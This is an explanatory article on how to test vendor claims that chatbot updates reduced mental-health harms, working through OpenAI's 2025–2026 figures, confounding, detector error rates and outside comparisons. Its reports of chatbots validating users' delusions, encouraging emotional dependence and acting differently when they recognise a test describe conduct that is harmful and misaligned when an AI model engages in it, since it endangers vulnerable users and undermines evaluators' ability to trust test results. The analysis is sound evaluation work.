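# Checking vendor claims that a model update improved safety: what would show fewer health harms

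## What a safety claim about an update says, and what it leaves open

AI companies keep changing their chatbots after people have started using them. Any such change is an *update*, whether it is a new version of the underlying model, a switch in the model that most users get by default, or an added safeguard such as a pointer to a crisis line. Companies often present updates as safety improvements and attach a number. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported a 65 to 80 percent drop in answers that fell short of the company's standards on mental health. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published the following May, reported a 50 percent improvement in safe responses during long conversations about suicide and self-harm.

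Both numbers describe what the chatbot wrote. An *undesired response* is an answer that breaks the company's written rules for good behaviour, such as by going along with a user's delusion. A *health outcome* is something that happens to a person, such as death, self-harm, a hospital admission, a psychotic episode or a failed treatment. The two are probably related, and a company has good reason to want fewer undesired responses. But a parent or regulator who reads that an update made a chatbot safer probably takes it to mean that fewer people will get hurt, which neither number measures.

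OpenAI got its May 2026 percentage from an *offline evaluation*, a test run on prepared prompts or simulated users, outside real use. The test conversations imitated high-risk situations. When safe responses have "improved by 50 percent", the drop in unsafe ones depends on the starting rate. Unsafe responses fall by a third if safe ones rise from 40 to 60 percent of the test, but by three quarters if safe ones rise from 60 to 90 percent.

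### Fewer than what?

Suppose a company ships an update on 1 March, and someone wants to know whether it prevented health harms over the following year. They need to compare the number of harms that occurred with the new version to the number that would have occurred in the same people over the same period with the old one.

$$\text{effect of the update} = H_{\text{new}} - H_{\text{old}}$$

A negative result means that the update prevented harm. Nobody can observe $H_{\text{old}}$, because the new version was in place that year. A researcher has to estimate it from a *comparator*, which may be the earlier version, another product or another group of people. The estimate is only as good as the comparator's resemblance to the same year with the old version in place.

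"The same people" includes users who dislike the new version and leave. If a vulnerable person quits an updated chatbot, moves to a less safe one and comes to harm there, that harm counts toward $H_{\text{new}}$, even though the company's logs will show one fewer vulnerable user.

Whether an update reduced harm is also a narrower question than whether chatbots hurt people at all. A product could contribute to many injuries even after an update that prevented some, or to very few even if the update made no difference.

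The easiest comparison to make is a *pre-post comparison*, which takes the same measure before and after an update. For an update released on 1 March, the measure might be emergency visits for self-harm among users in the six months on either side of that date. The result will also reflect anything else that changed around then and affects self-harm. *Confounding* occurs when the groups or periods being compared differ in something other than the update that also affects the outcome. For example, a national crisis line that opened in the same month would confound the comparison, because it could lower self-harm with or without the update.

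Reviewers of medical evidence have a low opinion of before-and-after comparisons that lack a control group. *Social prescribing*, a systematic review of schemes that refer patients to community activities, calls them "inherently weak evaluative designs". *Interventions to Enhance COVID-19 Pandemic Health Literacy in Health Professionals* graded 74 such studies and rated 73 of them weak. *Targeted Drug Administration to Reduce Malaria Transmission* rated two at critical risk of bias, its worst category, because of their design. A before-and-after result can still be true, and a large, abrupt change with no competing explanation can be convincing. But by the standards applied to malaria drugs, a before-and-after figure alone would be weak evidence that a chatbot update improved safety.

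A longer run of measurements helps because it shows whether the outcome was already falling before the update, but reviewers still have other things to check. *Effectiveness of brief interventions* reprints criteria for studies of this type from a group within Cochrane, an international network that reviews health research. The criteria include whether the intervention was independent of other changes and whether it was unlikely to affect data collection.

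That second item matters for chatbots because an update can change how cases are counted as well as the product itself. Suppose a company improves both its model and the software that flags conversations about suicide. The better software finds more of these conversations, so the number of recorded crises rises even if the true number stays the same. *Ascertainment*, the way cases are noticed and recorded, can also change for reasons outside the company, such as a news story that leads doctors to start asking patients about chatbots. OpenAI gave a similar warning in 2025, saying that its measuring tools evolve, so later measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

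### When the users change and the product doesn't

A small invented example shows that confounding can make an update look safer even when it had no effect on safety.

A hypothetical chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 2 percent are at high risk. Each year, 100 per 100,000 high-risk users suffer a serious event such as a suicide attempt, compared with 1 per 100,000 other users. A year later, the chatbot has 2,000,000 users, of whom 1 percent are at high risk, and the rate in each group is unchanged.

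| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| High-risk users | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Events among them (100 per 100,000) | 20 | 20 |
| Other users | 980,000 | 1,980,000 |
| Events among them (1 per 100,000) | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| All events | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Events per 100,000 users | 2.98 | 1.99 |

The overall rate has fallen by a third, while the number of events has risen from about 30 to about 40. If the company had released an update between the two years, it could truthfully report that serious events per user were down 33 percent since the release. But in this example the update had no effect, because the same 2,000,000 people would also have had 39.8 events in the second year with the old version. The rate fell because the million newcomers were mostly low-risk people. They also added ten events, which they would have had with either version.

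A change in the mix of users can also hide a real improvement if the high-risk share grows. An update might prevent a fifth of all events in both groups, lowering the rates to 80 and 0.8 per 100,000, while the high-risk share of users grows from 2 to 3 percent, perhaps because people hear that the chatbot is good to talk to in a crisis. The overall rate would then be 3.18 per 100,000, which is 7 percent higher than before, even though the rate fell in both groups.

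The usual remedy is to compare high-risk users before the update with high-risk users after it, and to do the same separately for everyone else. In the table, this comparison correctly shows no change in either group's rate. But it depends on knowing who is at high risk, ideally from something recorded before the update, such as a past hospital admission. Inferring risk from what people type is less reliable, because a new model may change what they type.

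A doubling of users between two measurements would not be unusual for ChatGPT. It had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to figures OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in a speech covered in Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). In March 2025 it had 500 million, so even if every March user stayed, at least three in eight of the October users were new. CTV News reported 900 million by late February 2026, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a September figure of 1.2 billion for all of the company's users.

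After growth on this scale, "ChatGPT users" in two different years can't be treated as one population, though the growth alone doesn't show whether the later arrivals are at lower, higher or about the same risk as the early adopters. Changes in the mix of users can also affect rates of undesired responses. If newcomers mostly ask for recipes and help with spreadsheets, the share of all answers that go badly wrong will fall without any change to the model. Counting only sensitive conversations removes much of this problem, but some of those are much harder to handle than others, and the mix of easier and harder ones can change too.

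### From test score to health outcome

Even with a perfect comparator, evaluators have to decide what to compare. For a better test score to lead to fewer people in hospital, the improvement has to carry over to the answers real users get, those answers have to change what users do, and those actions have to affect their health. An update can succeed at one step and fail at the next, and each step needs different evidence.

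The direct evidence of whether an update made real use safer is a sample of *production traffic*, the conversations that real users have with the deployed product, graded by the same rules before and after the update. Usually only the company can draw such a sample. Outsiders have to rely on offline evaluations, which can mislead in either direction. OpenAI picks hard cases for its own tests and cautions that the error rates in them do not represent average production traffic. The version tested may also differ from the one people use, because most outside evaluators send their prompts through an interface meant for software developers, whereas most users open an app. When Transluce, a research organisation, ran a large test of chatbots with simulated users in crisis in 2026, it got special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study how the apps and developer interfaces differ.

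Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term "evaluation gap" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to mean that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use. Two of their examples bear on health. In one study, language models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice and agreeing with users' false beliefs, yet they scored about the same on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. In another study, set in medicine, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which is another reason not to infer their behaviour in use from test results.

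Part of the gap comes from how people build the tests. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items for comparing models. They coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the counts as indicative. They found that 81 percent covered only risks the designers had defined in advance, and 68 percent used single exchanges of one prompt and one answer. A model could therefore do well on most of these benchmarks without anyone having tested it in long conversations. In mental health, the feared cases tend to involve such conversations, in which a belief or a plan builds up gradually.

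Yu and colleagues suggest a partial fix: weight each failure rate by how often that kind of request appears in real conversations. They try it on Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused 97.8 percent of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1 percent of hateful ones, so it failed about twice as often on hateful prompts. Hateful requests are also more common in real use, so weighting widens the gap, to roughly 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate. (Their figures for two other categories don't follow from their own formula, but that doesn't undermine the idea.) The result is still an estimate of how many bad answers people receive, and it doesn't measure what they did afterwards.

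What users do after a chatbot responds is probably the least studied link between a model update and health harms. When a chatbot gives a distressed person a crisis line number, the person may call it, close the window, rephrase the question until the answer changes, or go to another chatbot. Researchers can't reliably tell which from the transcript alone, so they have to ask users later, check with the crisis line, or randomly assign users to different versions of the model and compare what they do.

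Researchers who lack such data sometimes estimate only exposure. For example, Yu and colleagues built a benchmark of mental health scenarios for American teenagers and combined the scores with estimates of how many teenagers use each chatbot. In scenarios about suicide attempts that led to injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5 percent of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was still about 14 times larger for the OpenAI model, because the researchers put ChatGPT's share of this use at 59 percent and Claude's at 3 percent. They state that the burden figure is not an estimate of how many teenagers came to harm. The figure is useful for deciding where to look first, but it would be very weak evidence that an update reduced suicide attempts, and they don't present it as such.

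A *surrogate endpoint* is an earlier step in the chain, measured in place of the final health outcome because it is quicker or easier to observe. Doctors use blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes, based on trials that measured both. A rate of undesired responses would also be a surrogate if it were offered as a sign of fewer suicides. Similar work on chatbot answers has hardly begun, although a trial in Kenyan clinics of AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' decisions, measured both errors and patients' health.

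Without such a check, the size of an improvement in the surrogate is a poor guide to the size of the benefit. Yu and colleagues note that halving a toxicity score, which rates how abusive a text is, need not halve the harm, because nobody has established how the two are related. They also found that 79 percent of the 210 benchmarks relied on pass-or-fail rates, and that only 36 distinguished harms by severity.

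An invented example shows how much severity can matter. Suppose a model gives a million undesired responses a year. Of these, 900,000 are mild lapses, such as leaving out a crisis line, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a serious injury. The other 100,000 are grave, such as encouraging a plan for suicide, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The expected number of serious injuries is 9 from the mild responses and 100 from the grave ones. Suppose an update then halves the number of undesired responses. If it fixed only mild ones, expected injuries would fall from 109 to 104, a drop of about 5 percent. If it fixed every grave one and 400,000 mild ones, they would fall to 5, a drop of about 95 percent. In both cases, the company would announce a 50 percent reduction in undesired responses, because a pass-or-fail score counts mild and grave responses the same.

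Direct evidence of health harm comes from hospital records, death registers and accounts from the people affected. So far, it consists mostly of accounts. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gathers 185 reports of mental health harm linked to chatbots, 95 from the people concerned and 90 from relatives, friends or partners. Raters found descriptions consistent with delusional beliefs in 102 reports, and in 50 of these the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. Unlike benchmark results, the reports are about real people, and they suggest what kinds of harm to look for. But the people who came forward selected themselves, and nobody knows how many others had similar experiences and kept quiet, or how many would have become ill without a chatbot. The reports therefore can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, let alone to compare rates between an old version and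 a new one.

Medicine already goes further with the *post-market study*, which examines a product's effects after it has gone on sale or into general use. A study of a chatbot could enrol consenting users, note which model each of them had and when, and follow their hospital records for a year. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" deserves its own diagnosis, argues for monitoring products after release because testing beforehand cannot anticipate every harm. It proposes adapting the Yellow Card scheme, through which people in the United Kingdom report suspected side effects of medicines to the regulator. Such a scheme would probably catch harms that now surface only in the press or in court, but it would collect only the cases that people choose to report. To judge an update, researchers would also need to know how many people used each version, how ill they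 were to begin with, and what happened to those who never filed a report.

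## OpenAI's claim of 65 to 80 percent fewer undesired responses

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI replaced the August version of ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, with one it had trained to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, for example by writing ideal answers or rating the models' responses. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, redirected sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks in long sessions. On 27 October it announced that undesired responses had fallen by 65 to 80 percent.

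OpenAI looked at psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, meaning an attachment to the chatbot at the expense of someone's relationships, obligations or well-being. It estimated that in a given week 0.07 percent of active users showed possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency, 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened attachment. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applied these rates to 800 million weekly users and got 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. Some people belong to more than one group, so the total number of people is lower than the sum of these figures. The estimates cover users who seemed to be in trouble, many of whom would presumably have been in trouble without a chatbot.

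For each area, OpenAI gave three kinds of evidence about the model's answers: an estimate from production traffic, ratings by clinicians, and an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations.

| Area | Production traffic: fall since August's GPT-5 | Clinicians: fall compared with GPT-4o | Automated test: answers that met the rules, August to October | Same test: fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
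| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% (677 answers) | 27% to 92% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 answers) | 77% to 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (507 answers) | 50% to 97% | 94% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. For example, failures in the psychosis and mania test fell from 73 in 100 to 8 in 100, a drop of 89 percent. The headline range of 65 to 80 percent comes from the production traffic column. Depending on the column, the same update cut undesired responses by 39 to 94 percent.

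### Two different starting points

Some of that spread comes from using different baselines. The clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the traffic estimates and automated tests compared it with August's GPT-5. So the clinicians' 39 percent isn't a more cautious estimate of the same improvement as the 65 percent next to it.

If all these percentages described the same conversations, judged in the same way, the October model would give 61 undesired responses about psychosis and mania for every 100 from GPT-4o. If that is 65 percent fewer than August's GPT-5 gave, the August model would have given 174. The same calculation gives 137 for suicide and self-harm and 290 for emotional reliance. The August model would then have been much worse than GPT-4o, and a good part of the October update's improvement would have reversed that decline.

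More likely, the conversations and graders differed too much for the sum to be meaningful. But OpenAI's announcement didn't compare GPT-4o with August's GPT-5, so a reader can't rule out the first explanation. This matters to anyone who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 that autumn, because the headline figure measures the change from a model they may have used for only a few weeks.

### How much weight the clinicians' ratings can bear

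Pairs of clinicians agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether an answer was desirable. These figures may overstate their reliability, because raters also agree by chance. Two raters who each marked half of the answers undesirable at random would agree 50 percent of the time. If they each marked a fifth undesirable at random, they would agree 68 percent of the time. OpenAI calls the clinicians' reliability "fair" but doesn't give the share of answers they marked undesirable, so it's hard to tell how far their agreement exceeded chance.

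Still, random disagreement would make the improvement look smaller than it was. Suppose each clinician misjudges 15 percent of acceptable answers and 15 percent of undesired ones. Two clinicians would then agree about 75 percent of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), close to what OpenAI found. If the true share of undesired responses fell from 40 to 10 percent, a drop of three quarters, these clinicians would record a fall from 43 to 22 percent, or about half.

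Disagreement on principle is harder to deal with. Platformer notes that there is little consensus on what a chatbot should do when someone mentions self-harm or seems deluded. It says a hotline number is better than nothing but easy to ignore. If clinicians are split on whether offering a number is enough, the score depends on which clinicians a company asks. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the raters knew which model had written each answer. GPT-4o had a recognisably warm style, so some raters could probably have guessed.

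The samples were also fairly small. They total 1,814, which matches OpenAI's count of more than 1,800 rated responses, so each sample probably includes answers from both models. If each model gave half of the 677 answers on psychosis and mania, and clinicians rejected 40 percent of GPT-4o's, sampling error alone would give the reported 39 percent reduction a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 23 to 51 percent. Some improvement is likely, at least by these raters' standards.

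### A test made from old failures

The automated tests show the largest gains, but there are good reasons to discount their size. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the company's safety report on the model, staff built the tests from cases that existing models were handling badly. Such cases are useful to developers, who learn little from a test that every model passes, but choosing them biases the comparison in the new model's favor.

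If two equally safe models each mishandle a tenth of sensitive prompts, but not the same tenth, the second will do far better than the first on a test made up of prompts the first got wrong. Choosing prompts this way could explain some of the rise from 27 to 92 percent, although it's hard to believe that it explains all of it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published two weeks later, describes the test conversations as typically very long and seeded with bad answers from past models. The new model therefore has to break off a conversation in which an older model has already answered badly. This ability is useful, but people who talk only to the new model may rarely need it.

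A language model graded the answers by checking whether each one contained anything that OpenAI's policies disallow. OpenAI's announcement includes what appear to be the same mental health and emotional reliance scores, but describes them as the share of answers that comply with "desired behaviors". That is a higher standard, because an answer can contain nothing OpenAI disallows and still not help a frightened person.

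OpenAI also trains and grades the model against the same detailed guides to ideal and undesired behaviour, which it calls taxonomies. A model trained this way will tend to score well even where the guides are mistaken, because the grading repeats the mistake. One of OpenAI's examples shows how this could happen. A user tells ChatGPT that they prefer talking to AIs over real people. In the improved answer, ChatGPT says kind things about human friends, then asks what feels better about talking to the chatbot. Platformer points out that this invites a compliment from someone whose dependence the chatbot is supposed to be reducing. OpenAI published this as an example of a good answer, so its grader would presumably pass it.

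Having clinicians judge answers by their own standards is a partial check on this. It would be a better check if none of them had helped write the ideal answers, but OpenAI doesn't say how many did.

The scores are also not reliable to the three decimal places reported. In November, OpenAI ran the August and October models through its tests again. The large gain on mental health remained, with the August model scoring 0.251 and the October model 0.944, where 1 would mean no disallowed answers. The August model's score on emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.688, although OpenAI had announced no change to the model. On one of the two self-harm tests, which concerns users' intent, OpenAI had originally reported a rise from 0.874 to 0.933, but in November both models scored 0.893.

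GPT-5.1 Instant, the new model in that November report, did slightly worse than its predecessor on several of the offline tests, including those for mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI called the changes in these two areas slight regressions, which fairly describes the scores: mental health fell from 0.944 to 0.883 and emotional reliance from 0.986 to 0.945. But the failure rate doubled for mental health and nearly quadrupled for emotional reliance. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which different groups of users get different versions during the same period. In those real conversations, unlike in the offline tests, mental health responses seemed to have improved a little, though with low statistical confidence.

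OpenAI researchers later checked how well tests before release had predicted changes in real use, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Tests made of difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Replaying recent real conversations with the new model predicted it correctly 92 percent of the time. These figures pool several kinds of misbehaviour and may not hold exactly for mental health, but they are a strong reason to trust the traffic estimates of 65 and 80 percent more than the much larger gains on the automated tests.

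### Finding rare conversations

The traffic estimates pose a separate difficulty because OpenAI can't have people read billions of messages. It depends on software to find the relevant conversations.

Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of users who show signs of psychosis or mania (its sensitivity) and doesn't flag 99.9 percent of everyone else (its specificity). These figures are hypothetical, since OpenAI hasn't published its own, and generous. At OpenAI's estimated prevalence of 0.07 percent, 700 of every million users show signs, and the detector flags 630 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other 999,300, or about 999 people.

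$$\frac{630}{630 + 999} \approx 39\%$$

About six in ten flags are wrong. Without a correction for these errors, the detector would put the prevalence at 0.16 percent, more than double the true figure. The share of correct flags falls from 86 percent at a specificity of 99.99 percent to 6 percent at 99 percent. OpenAI estimates that 0.01 percent of individual messages contain such signs, and at that rate only about 8 percent of the original detector's flags would be correct.

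OpenAI explains the same problem in a footnote by comparing it to a medical test for a rare disease. It says that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly. It calls the prevalence figures its best current estimates and expects they may change materially.

False alarms can also distort a comparison between two models. Suppose a fifth of the 630 users whom the detector correctly flagged got an undesired response, and none of the 999 others did. The rate would be 126 out of 1,629 flagged users, or 7.7 percent. If an adjustment to the detector then lowered its specificity from 99.9 to 99.8 percent, it would flag about 1,000 more people who were fine, and the rate would drop to 4.8 percent. Undesired responses would appear to have fallen by 38 percent even though the chatbot hadn't changed. OpenAI doesn't say whether it ran one fixed detector over both the August and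 the October conversations, which would rule out this explanation for its result.

Even with a fixed detector, the rate of undesired responses can fall while the number stays the same, because the chatbot's answers influence what people write next. Suppose the detector flags 1,000 conversations under the old version, and 100 of them contain an undesired response. The new version asks people more directly whether they are thinking of suicide. Another 1,000 users say yes, the detector flags their conversations too, and they all get a good answer. The rate halves from 10 to 5 percent, but 100 people still get a bad answer.

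The rate can also rise while fewer people get a bad answer. If the new version calms 600 of the original 1,000 conversations before they become alarming enough to flag, the other 400 will probably be the hardest. If 60 of those go wrong, the rate has risen from 10 to 15 percent, though 40 fewer people got a bad answer. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include a count of people who received an undesired response, out of all users. Such a count would avoid both errors, provided the detector still caught the same kinds of cases.

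### "Prove it"

Two weeks before the announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health problems and would soon allow erotic content for verified adults. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, responded in a *New York Times* essay on 28 October with the demand "Prove it" (quoted in Tangermann, *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users*). Adler called the new prevalence figures a great first step but objected that OpenAI had published them "without comparison to rates from the past few months". In the essay, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*, he wanted regular public reports, perhaps every quarter, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety matters.

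The objection is sound, but it applies to the number of users in distress. For ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI did give a comparison with earlier rates, at least as percentage changes. Prevalence figures over time would also be hard to interpret, given how fast ChatGPT's user base was growing and how sensitive the detectors are.

But regular reports would have an advantage over a single announcement because the company couldn't choose when to publish. Adler had warned earlier, in a post quoted in Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that makes them look good. A quarterly series made with a fixed detector would also show a sudden jump, which is probably the most important thing to know about after an update.

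Platformer also asked for new data within six months or a year on whether the changes had made the harms less common. As of early October 2026, OpenAI didn't appear to have repeated any of the three prevalence estimates. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, promised tests with longer simulated conversations but gave no new rates. In October 2026 the company released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of Reuters' coverage, mentions time spent and break reminders but no rates of distress. Nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder paused or stopped within five minutes, which OpenAI took as a sign that its measures work. That is hard to judge without knowing how many would have stopped in those five minutes anyway.

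OpenAI has also published useful estimates of how often its models break the rules in ordinary use. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), released in March, researchers took real conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrite the last answer. Software then labelled the results. The estimated rate of disallowed answers on mental health fell from 54 to 27 per million, on emotional reliance from 162 to 96, and on self-harm from 36 to 27. These rates are shares of all the models' output, before any other safeguards took effect.

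Both models answer the same messages, so this method avoids the problem of users writing different things to different models. It can't show how a person would have replied to the new answer, or where the conversation would have gone after that. OpenAI also reported in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that when a model rewrote its own answers, the rates differed from those of the original answers. The company called the method "still experimental" and said its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. The March comparison set GPT-5.2's rates against those of GPT-5.4's rewritten answers, so some of the apparent halving on mental health could come from the rewriting.

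These rates are also hard to reconcile with those from October, when OpenAI estimated that 100 messages per million showed signs of psychosis or mania. Compared with that estimate, 54 bad answers per million would mean that GPT-5.2 Thinking mishandled about half of such messages, yet it scored 97.5 percent in OpenAI's test with simulated users. The two estimates most likely count different things, since the later one includes isolated delusions. The models and users had also changed in the meantime.

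OpenAI has given less information about the default model, which most people use. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, reports that online experiments showed no increase in undesired responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, but doesn't give the rates. In simulated conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.2 Instant had scored 0.976, GPT-5.3 Instant 0.924 and GPT-5.5 Instant 0.913, so GPT-5.5 Instant failed more than three times as often as GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI described the two latest models as largely comparable and said it would investigate why its offline and online results differed. In September it called its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios", again based on challenging requests and on people trying to provoke bad answers. Independent testing by Transluce does support a general trend towards better answers for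 users in obvious crisis.

### Risk that builds up slowly

The May 2026 update aimed to help ChatGPT recognize risks that single messages don't reveal. A question about medicine doses may be harmless on its own but alarming after an hour of talk about hopelessness. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to give more weight to earlier parts of a conversation, and it added "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. A separate model writes the notes, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only where there is a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored on average 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for accuracy. These averages don't show how many notes were badly wrong, and a wrong note might lead ChatGPT to overlook a suicidal person or mistakenly treat someone as suicidal.

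OpenAI reported four gains in safe responses, ranging from 16 to 52 percent, but not the scores behind them. If the gains are relative, they limit how high the starting scores could have been. A score can't exceed 100 percent, so a gain of 50 percent means the starting score was at most 67 percent. The last two columns of the table below show how much unsafe responses would have fallen from two possible starting scores.

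| Test | Gain in safe responses | Highest possible starting score | Fall in unsafe responses, starting from 20% safe | Starting from 60% safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% | 13% | 75% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86% | 4% | 24% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% | 10% | 59% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 66% | 13% | 78% |

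So before the update, ChatGPT gave an unsafe response at least a third of the time in the long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had announced that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in long conversations chosen for their difficulty. Both statements can be true because OpenAI built the new test around a kind of failure that the earlier test evidently didn't capture well. But a parent who read the first announcement could not have known that this gap remained.

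A percentage improvement also doesn't show how often such conversations occur. If 10,000 people a week have a long conversation in which signs of suicide risk build up gradually, and the share who get an unsafe response falls from 40 to 10 percent, then 3,000 fewer people a week get one. If only 100 people a week have such a conversation, the same improvement means 30 fewer. OpenAI describes these cases as rare, but with hundreds of millions of users, that could mean 100 people a week or 10,000.

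## Outside tests that compare old and new models

OpenAI's figures did not show whether the first version of GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o, the model it replaced. In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online harm, published a comparison of the two. Its researchers gave both models the same 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse, and counted 63 harmful answers from GPT-5 and 52 from GPT-4o.

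That is 52.5 percent against 43.3 percent, so the newer model did worse by about 9 percentage points. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap would be

$$0.092 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.525 \times 0.475}{120} + \frac{0.433 \times 0.567}{120}} = 0.092 \pm 0.126$$

or about −3 to +22 points. On this calculation GPT-5 could have been a little safer than GPT-4o or a great deal worse.

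But the samples weren't independent, because both models answered the same prompts. Some prompts are so provocative that both models would fail, and others are so mild that neither would, so these prompts don't help tell the models apart. A paired test uses only the prompts where one model gave a harmful answer and the other didn't, and checks whether the same model failed on most of them.

The totals, 63 failures for GPT-5 and 52 for GPT-4o, don't show how easily the difference could have arisen by chance. GPT-5 may have failed on every prompt that GPT-4o failed on, plus 11 more. If the models were equally safe, all 11 disagreements would go against GPT-5 by chance only about once in 1,000 times. Or GPT-5 alone may have failed on 31 prompts and GPT-4o alone on 20, and a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in six. Only the prompt-by-prompt results can show which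 case is closer to the truth.

OpenAI replied that the Center had used the interface for software developers rather than ChatGPT itself, and that the test predated the October update. OpenAI is right about the timing, so the result can't count against that update. But it is weak evidence that safety declined with the August switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5, a decline that the October update may have partly reversed.

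### The same prompts with a different grader

Slingshot, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, has since used the Center's prompts on later versions of ChatGPT. According to MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026), Slingshot found that ChatGPT 5.2 gave harmful answers 42 percent of the time and Ash 6 percent. All the models did well on direct questions about suicide.

The difference between Slingshot's 42 percent and the Center's 52.5 percent for GPT-5 can be read as progress only if both used the same definition of harmful. Slingshot's lower figure might seem more credible because Slingshot is a competitor with no commercial reason to flatter ChatGPT, but that doesn't make the two figures comparable.

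Changing the grader can greatly change a safety score. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested every combination of prompts and scoring methods from five safety benchmarks on 13 open-source models. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that same answer. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the benchmark's own scorer, which counts almost any answer to a forbidden question as a failure, marked 97 percent of the answers unsafe. The JailbreakBench scorer, which checks for specific harmful details, marked 12 percent unsafe.

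Across the experiment, unsafe rates typically varied more when the researchers changed the scorer than when they changed the prompts, though they call this suggestive because they tested a small sample of models. The benchmarks mostly cover requests for harmful help, such as with fraud, so the rates don't carry over to suicide or psychosis, but the problem of results depending on the scorer does. To compare an old version with a new one, a tester has to use the same scorer for both. The Center did this, but a reader who combines two reports does not.

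### Better at noticing danger, freer with advice

A single harmful-answer rate can also hide changes in opposite directions. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) compared GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, after many users complained that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scripts of ten user messages each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and romantic attachment to the chatbot. Each model went through each script five times, producing 2,100 answers in total. An automated judge scored every answer from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

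| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Overall | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

Empathy hardly changed. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis but worse at avoiding advice they should have left to a professional. Both changes were larger in some scenarios than the averages suggest. In a scenario about a minor who self-harms, GPT-4o scored 3.6 on crisis detection in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In the panic attack scenario, the advice safety score dropped from 9.68 to 7.64.

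These results don't clearly show that GPT-5-mini was safer overall. The overall score gives crisis detection a weight of 30 percent and advice safety 20 percent, and swapping those weights nearly eliminates the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini. Even with the original weights, the overall difference between the three models was small enough to be due to chance. A vendor could truthfully cite these results as evidence of better crisis detection, as could a critic claiming more unsafe advice.

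The changes in crisis detection and advice safety are less certain than they look. In their significance tests, Keeman and Keeman treat the 70 conversations per model as independent, although they come from only 14 scripts. Five runs of one script tend to resemble each other, so the uncertainty is larger than the tests suggest. GPT-5-mini is also a smaller version of GPT-5, which makes it an odd successor to GPT-4o. None of the 14 scripts is about psychosis. A study in *JAMA Psychiatry* the same month, March 2026, tested three versions of ChatGPT with psychotic prompts.

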